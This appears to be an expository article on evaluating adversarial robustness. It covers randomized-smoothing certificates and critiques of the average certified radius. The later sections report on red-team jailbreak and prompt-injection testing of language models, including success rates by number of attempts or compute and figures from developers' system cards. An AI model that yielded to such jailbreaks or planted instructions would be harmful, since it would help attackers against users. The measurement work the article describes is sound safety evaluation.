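The guarantee comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, adversarial training and MTL-IBP do equally well under attack, but adversarial training classifies 79% of unaltered images correctly and MTL-IBP only 54%. A network of this design with standard training reaches 91.27%. A buyer who expects few attacks would have good reason to prefer a network without the guarantee.

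### Randomized smoothing

Formal verification fails on large networks because it analyses their internal structure. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers. It builds a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, which returns the answer the original network gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

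The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each colour value changes by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To certify one image, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They run 100 noisy copies of the image through the network and note the most common answer.
2. They run 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that answer comes up.
3. They calculate p, a lower limit on the true probability of that answer, which holds with 99.9% confidence.
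4. If p is above one half, they certify the answer within the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise the procedure abstains.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. About 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9,

radius = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula comes from imagining the worst network that would still give the answer 90% of the time under noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that this network has a straight decision boundary, 1.28σ away from the image, at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance δ towards the boundary, the share of noisy copies that still get the old answer is

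Φ(1.28 − δ/σ).

A change of 0.3 lowers the probability of the original answer from 90% to about 75%. A change of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point the smoothed classifier may change its answer. Any other network with the same 90% would withstand a change at least as large. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved if the tester knows only the probabilities of the answers. For a linear classifier with two classes, the radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

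A tester who also knows an upper limit q on the probability of the second most common answer can use

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If q is 5% in the example, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.73. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version of the formula can certify an answer even when p is below one half. For example, with p = 45% and q = 20%, the radius is 0.18, while the simpler formula certifies nothing.

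### Why the radius has a cap

A probability of exactly 1 would give an infinite radius, but no finite sample can establish it. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the lower limit on the probability is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.001, the largest possible radius grows very slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit p | Certified radius |
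|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 1.91. The certified curve drops to zero there however robust the classifier is, so the drop does not show that attacks of size 2 succeed.

Sampling error reduces the radius less when the copies are further from unanimous agreement. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, compared with 0.64 if the probability were known to be exactly 0.9. If the tester makes only 100 copies and 90 agree, the radius falls to about 0.38.

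More noise raises the cap on the certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For radius 3.0 they needed σ = 1.00, which certified 12% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) attributes part of the lost accuracy to the way smoothing shrinks the region of inputs that belong to a narrow class. With enough noise, the region vanishes.

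### The average certified radius

Researchers often summarize the results with the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over all test images, counting errors as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it averages accuracy over attack strengths, with equal weight on every radius up to the cap.

Published figures confirm that the average certified radius (ACR) is the area under the certified-accuracy curve. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports certified accuracies of 81.3%, 66.7%, 50.0% and 32.4% at radii 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for one CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25. The trapezoid rule gives an area of 0.434 up to radius 0.75. The reported ACR is 0.486, and the remaining 0.052 comes from radii between 0.75 and the cap at 0.95.

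ACR spread quickly after 2020, when *MACER* introduced a method that trains networks to maximise the certified radius directly. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these adapted the network and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR, though they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

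Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon average certified radius (ACR). Their first example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No attack can change its answer, so its certified radius on images of that class is always at the cap. The cap rises without limit as the number of noisy copies grows, so the classifier's ACR does too.

This is less of a concern with realistic numbers. On ten equally common classes with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38, while the best classifier in Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests has 0.844. The constant classifier would need more than 10^17 copies to match that. Raising σ is a far easier way to increase its ACR, because noise does not affect a classifier that ignores its input. At σ = 2.5, its ACR would be 0.95. Comparing classifiers only at the same σ, as Sun and colleagues do, prevents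 this.

The number of noisy copies can also reverse a ranking. With two equally common classes and σ = 1, Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gives the right answer on 90% of noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, 90% on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always has a higher average certified radius (ACR) than the classifier that gets every image right, even though the constant classifier gets half of them wrong. The accurate classifier's ACR can never exceed 1.28, while the constant classifier's reaches 1.91 with 100,000 copies.

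Sun and colleagues' most practical objection is that ACR rewards improvement on easy images far more than on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.025σ and raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. A developer who wants a high ACR therefore has reason to improve the network on images it already recognises and neglect the rest. They give the example of a face-recognition system with a high ACR that never learns some difficult faces.

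In ACR's defense, the larger radius is real, since an image with p = 0.999 does withstand larger changes. Any average of distances counts this extra distance. ACR fixes how much it counts relative to getting another image right, but how much it should count depends on the attackers.

### Testing the critique

Sun and colleagues tested whether training methods reflected this incentive. They compared newer published methods with Gaussian training, which only adds noise to the training images. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods led to more images with p close to 1, but also more with p close to 0. One of them, CAT-RS, trains differently on easy and hard images.

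They then built a method that deliberately favours easy images. After a warm-up period, it discards the training images that are still hard for the network and shows the easiest of the rest more often. It also searches for noise that fools the network on images the network already classifies correctly almost every time. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy at four radii.

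| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Ranking these four by ACR exactly reverses their order at radius 0. Like any average over strengths, ACR does not show that the curves cross.

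The evidence for a new record is mixed. At σ = 1.0, the new method discards 42% of the training images and clearly beats CAT-RS, by 0.844 to 0.815. At σ = 0.25, it leads by 0.564 to 0.562, but its mean over three training runs is 0.561, so that lead may be due to chance. On ImageNet, it sets no record but achieves 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's improvement over Gaussian training.

In some of the results, neglecting hard images also does less harm than the argument suggests. At σ = 0.25, discarding them and changing nothing else left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius in the table. At σ = 1.0, the same step lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly five points. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the complete method did at least as well as Gaussian training at all three noise levels. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that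 the field has made real progress at large radii.

Instead of ACR, they recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. If the number of noisy copies may vary, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p, measured with many copies. Readers can then calculate the results of other tests without running the network again. For example, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 1 with only 100 copies and 99% confidence requires p to be at least 0.81. Sun and colleagues' classifier achieves this on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images. But two classifiers' distributions can cross, as accuracy curves can, and then neither classifier is better overall.

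The paper seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, and the measure remains in use. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies smoothing to models that handle both pictures and text, still treats ACR as an important quantity. To study how much is lost by using fewer noisy copies, it also averages certified accuracy over required values of p spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. This puts 68% of the weight on radii below σ. With unlimited copies, each correctly classified image then contributes 2p − 1, so an increase in p counts the same near 1 as anywhere else. In Sun and colleagues' two-class example, the constant classifier would score 0.5 and its rival 0.8, which reverses their ACR ranking solely because the radii are weighted differently.

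### Computing cost

Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. They therefore certified only 500 ImageNet images, so the 49% figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The paper proposes training a second network to predict the radius and calibrating its predictions so that they are reliable with high probability.

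Smoothing works with networks of any size. However, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy falls sharply if the network was not trained on noisy images. A buyer who wants a certificate for an existing product may therefore have to retrain the network first.

Predicting with the smoothed classifier takes less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy copies of each image, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can also cause abstentions by altering an image until two answers are almost equally likely. The guarantee against wrong answers still holds, but a content filter that often abstains may be of little use.

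### Changes outside the guarantee

A radius that looks large under one norm can be tiny under another. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has about 150,000 colour values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows only a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so the same radius then allows a larger change to each value. On CIFAR-10, any ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 1.74, so a tester can roughly compare the two kinds of certificate. Sun and colleagues' classifiers have certified accuracies of about 23% at radius 1.75, compared with 35.41% for MTL-IBP at 8/255. At 2/255, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy between 59.3% and 69.1%, so it may match MTL-IBP's 64.41%.

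Neither kind of certificate gives much assurance about a rotated photograph, because it differs greatly from the original under both norms. Formal methods can cover such changes if the developer describes them mathematically. ISO/IEC's example is a proof that an image of a car keeps its label under any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

The same problem arises in audio classification. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) compares adding noise to the sound wave with adding it to a log-mel representation, which records the loudness of each frequency band. On a set of environmental sounds, adding noise to the log-mel representation gave the higher certified accuracy, 68.42% against 65.53%. But the radius limits changes to the wave in one case and to the log-mel representation in the other, so the figures do not show which system is safer against an altered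 recording.

Both figures count any certified radius above zero, so they also hide how large the radius is. In the paper's test on spoken keywords, the typical radius grew about eightfold as the noise level rose eightfold, but certified accuracy stayed between 92.10% and 92.65%.

A certificate can also fail because of an error in the proof or the software. Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) recertifies another team's classifier after finding that a theorem and its proof used different probabilities. It does not claim that its own certificates would hold against an attacker who exploits rounding errors. Smoothing also adds a small statistical risk. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to 10 false certificates in 10,000 would be unsurprising.

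These conditions are easy to overlook when a seller advertises a product as guaranteed. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns that users' expectations of guarantees can create security risks, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes. At a minimum, a seller should state the norm, the radius, the confidence level, the share of test inputs covered, and whether the guarantee applies to the product as sold or only to a smoothed version of it.

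## Attack strength measured in queries or computation

Testers can measure the size of a change to an image, but they have no agreed way to do so for text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact. People who attack language models often write their text from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. Two common attacks are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model help with something its developers trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email.

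Testers measure the attacker's effort in attempts, queries or computation. One attempt may take several queries, for example in a conversation with several turns. Queries are a natural unit for online image classifiers because the provider can charge for them or limit their number.

Let S(n) be the share of test cases in which the model withstands all n attack attempts. Like robust accuracy, S(n) never rises as the attack gets stronger. The number of attempts needed for the first success replaces the minimal distance. Developers usually report 1 − S(n), the attack success rate within n attempts.

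### A 1% chance per attempt

Suppose each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. Then S(n) = 0.99ⁿ. The model withstands 99% of one-attempt attacks, 90% of ten-attempt attacks, 37% of hundred-attempt attacks and about 0.004% of thousand-attempt attacks. The table gives the model's averaged score for six sets of budgets.

| Numbers of attempts in the average | Averaged score |
|---|---|
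| 1, 10 and 100 | 75% |
| 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | 57% |
| 1, 100 and 1,000 | 45% |
| Every number from 1 to 100 | 63% |
| Every number from 1 to 1,000 | 9.9% |
| Every number from 1 to 10,000 | 1.0% |

The last two rows differ so much because the number of attempts an attacker can make has no natural limit, unlike the amount they can change an image. This model withstands 99 attempts on average before the first success. When the range is much longer than 99 attempts, the averaged score is roughly 99 divided by the length of the range, so a tester can make the score as low as they like by extending the range.

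A logarithmic axis, on which every tenfold increase counts equally, reduces this effect. The area from 1 to 1,000 is then 58%, and extending the range to 10,000 lowers it only to 44%. The axis naturally starts at one, the fewest attempts anyone can make. But if the range ends at 1,000, attackers who stop within ten attempts get a third of the weight. A plain average of accuracy at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts applies nearly the same weighting, even if the tester doesn't describe it as logarithmic.

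### Why real attempts are not independent

Test cases differ in difficulty, so a failed attempt on one case is evidence that the next attempt on it will fail too. The table compares three invented models that all withstand 99% of single attempts. On the first model, each attempt has a 1% chance of success in every case. On the second, the chance varies from case to case around a mean of 1%. On the third, attacks always succeed in one case out of 100 and never in the others.

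| Attempts | Same chance | Varied chances | One case always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22% | 99% |

Real results can resemble the third model. In July 2026, Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 5 in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios. Instead, all the successes came from one scenario.

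An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less robust, and its results also differed from what independent attempts would produce. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts, each with a 4.7% chance of success, would have given about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

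Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what happens when the chance of success varies between requests. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large n,

S(n) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.5, as in the second model above, quadrupling a large number of attempts halves the share of requests that survive. With identical chances, by contrast, every further 69 attempts at 1% would halve it. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) covers both patterns in a theoretical model borrowed from physics.

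A small α means that attacks almost never succeed on many of the requests. Its value depends on both the attack and the model. Feng and colleagues show that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini has a higher success rate than another on the first attempt but a lower one within 15 attempts. An average over 1 and 5 attempts could therefore favour a different attack from an average over 1 and 100 attempts.

Their formula also lets a tester estimate the success rate for a large number of attempts without running them all. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives the error as 1.25.) The estimate holds only for the requests and attack used to produce it, and it assumes that repeated attempts on one request are independent.

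That assumption fails when attackers learn from the model's replies, because their later attempts may be better than their first. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that the operator will notice the attack, as Anthropic points out, so someone allowed 200 attempts in a test might get far fewer in practice.

Scoring errors also accumulate with repeated attempts. An automatic judge, usually another language model, classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, independently each time, then after 1,000 attempts per request it will have flagged at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gave a harmful answer. Testers who use large budgets should therefore check the apparent successes by hand.

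A request usually counts as broken if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which examines how consistently jailbreaks work, counts it as broken only if every attempt succeeds. If each of five attempts has an independent 50% chance of success, the success rate is 97% by the usual count and 3% by the stricter one. The stricter count suits research on how reliable an attack is, but the usual count is the right one for security whenever one harmful answer is enough for the attacker.

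### Counting computation

Attempts are a poor unit for comparing different attacks, since one attempt can take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the computation instead. Their unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, and a TFLOP is a trillion of these. They estimate the cost of running a language model as

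2 × number of parameters × number of tokens,

where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the pieces of words it processes. They add the cost of any helper model and of the judge.

The experiments covered ten openly available models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The attacks used ready-made templates, repeated rewriting by a second language model, or a search guided by the target model's gradients. Each attack could make up to ten attempts on each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, and the researchers ran everything ten times.

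From these results they drew risk-compute curves. Each point on a curve corresponds to a limit on the number of attempts. Its height is the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within that limit, and its horizontal position is the average computation used per request. An attack stops at its first success, so this average can be lower than the limit allows, and curves for two models can end at different points even if the limit was ten attempts for both.

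Ehghaghi and colleagues reduce each curve to two numbers. One is a threshold measure, the average computation at which the attack first reaches 50% risk, or infinity if ten attempts are not enough. The other, average efficiency, is, as printed, the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation, which gives an average risk with no unit. The published tables give risk per TFLOP, so those values must have been divided by computation again.

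On the Tulu 3 base model, which had no safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request within ten attempts, so the success rate at ten attempts doesn't distinguish them. But reaching 50% risk took 9.2 TFLOPs with templates, 11.2 with rewriting and 59.3 with the gradient-based search.

The two summaries rank models almost identically. Under the rewriting attack, the order is the same for all nine tested models. With templates, two pairs of neighbouring models swap places. The table shows five of the nine models tested with templates.

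| Model | TFLOPs to 50% risk (higher is better) | Risk per 1,000 TFLOPs (lower is better) | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | 52.4 | 8.9 | 50% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 18.9 | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 16.0 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 23.0 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 22.1 | 86% |

In both pairs the difference in the first column is within the margin of error, so these swaps don't matter much. The gradient-based results contain a larger disagreement. For Qwen3-8B, the researchers reused attack prompts they had prepared on a much smaller model. These succeeded on only 15% of requests within ten attempts, the lowest rate of the ten models, and never reached 50% risk. Yet Qwen3-8B ranks eighth by risk per TFLOP, because the prompts took so little computation to prepare. The 15% success rate is more useful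 for judging whether an attack will succeed.

Both summaries also hide a change in ranking. Under the rewriting attack, ordinary Qwen3-4B is more robust than the version with extra safety training at low attack strength, but less robust at higher strength. The safety-trained version scores better on both summaries.

The computation an attack needs depends on the target model's size as well as its resistance. Reaching 50% risk with the gradient-based attack took 20.0 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 399.7 on the largest, which is about 15 times its size. Much of that increase must come from the extra computation needed to run the larger model. The larger model was also harder to break, since success within ten attempts fell from 99% to 73%. When the target is an online service, the operator pays to run the model and the attacker pays per query, so FLOPs may be a poor guide to what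 the attacker spends.

The absolute figures also need some caution, because a single call to the judge would take about 30 TFLOPs by the formula and token counts that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, but some of their totals are below 10 TFLOPs. Attacks were limited to ten attempts, so the results don't show how the models would do against someone who tries hundreds of times. Rankings were very similar on a second collection of requests, JailbreakBench, though some of its requests come from HarmBench.

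### What developers report

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives results for prompt injections at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer-use tests. With extended thinking, the attack success rate in the coding tests rose from 0.3% for one attempt to 10.0% within 200. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 17.7% to 70.0%.

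Anthropic lists these figures side by side without averaging them. On the benchmark with 1, 10 and 100 attempts, Opus 4.5 would average 66% of attacks withstood, but it withstood only 37% when attackers had 100 attempts.

The ranking can also change with the number of attempts. In the computer-use test with extended thinking, adding safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 lowered the attack success rate for one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%, but raised the rate within 200 attempts from 85.7% to 92.9%. Averaging the two budgets gives 51% with safeguards and 50% without, which makes the safeguards look slightly harmful. The 200-attempt rates are consistent with 14 scenarios, in which case the rise comes from a single scenario and could be chance. VentureBeat reports that in a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

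When VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and VentureBeat found no such results from Google or Meta.

OpenAI has since adopted the practice for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) plots the model's success rate against the attacker's budget, where the model succeeds at a budget of n only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This is S(n), a worst case over attempts. For indirect prompt injections, OpenAI instead averages over individual queries and reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79%, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average alone doesn't show how the remaining 0.21% is distributed. If it were an independent chance on every query, an attacker would have an 88% chance of at least one success in 1,000 queries.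 If it came from a few weak scenarios, most of the others would survive.

A per-attempt average can also rank models differently from a test with repeated attempts. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's indirect tests gave average attack success rates of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna the most robust. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports the reverse order on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, where success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The attacks and scenarios differed, so the number of attempts may not be the reason for the reversal.

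Anthropic's budgets have changed between cards. It retired the benchmark that allowed 100 attempts because its models were close to the best possible score, and the replacement allows 15. On the new benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 2.0% isn't comparable with Opus 4.5's 63% within 100 attempts, because both the attacks and the budgets are different.

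The same number of attempts can represent different strengths, depending on the attacker. OpenAI let human testers and GPT-Red, its automated attacker, attack GPT-5.1 in the same environments. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. A report that gives only the number of attempts therefore omits much of what determines the result.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses a difference instead of a curve. Its jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, was still a draft release in June 2026. For text models, MLCommons first measures ordinary safety with 1,200 prompts in twelve risk categories. It then applies publicly known jailbreaks and calculates what MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap:

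Resilience Gap = share of acceptable replies without an attack − share of acceptable replies under attack.

The formula does not include the number of attempts or average over budgets. A model that is unsafe even without an attack can have a small gap, so readers also need the two rates used to calculate it. The ISO/IEC draft's limit on lost performance has the same problem. MLCommons found that all 39 models tested scored worse under attack than in the ordinary safety test.

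Attack success also depends on the length of each conversation. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with conversations of several turns. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points for Nova Lite. Testers who report success by number of attempts should therefore also state how many turns each attempt allows.
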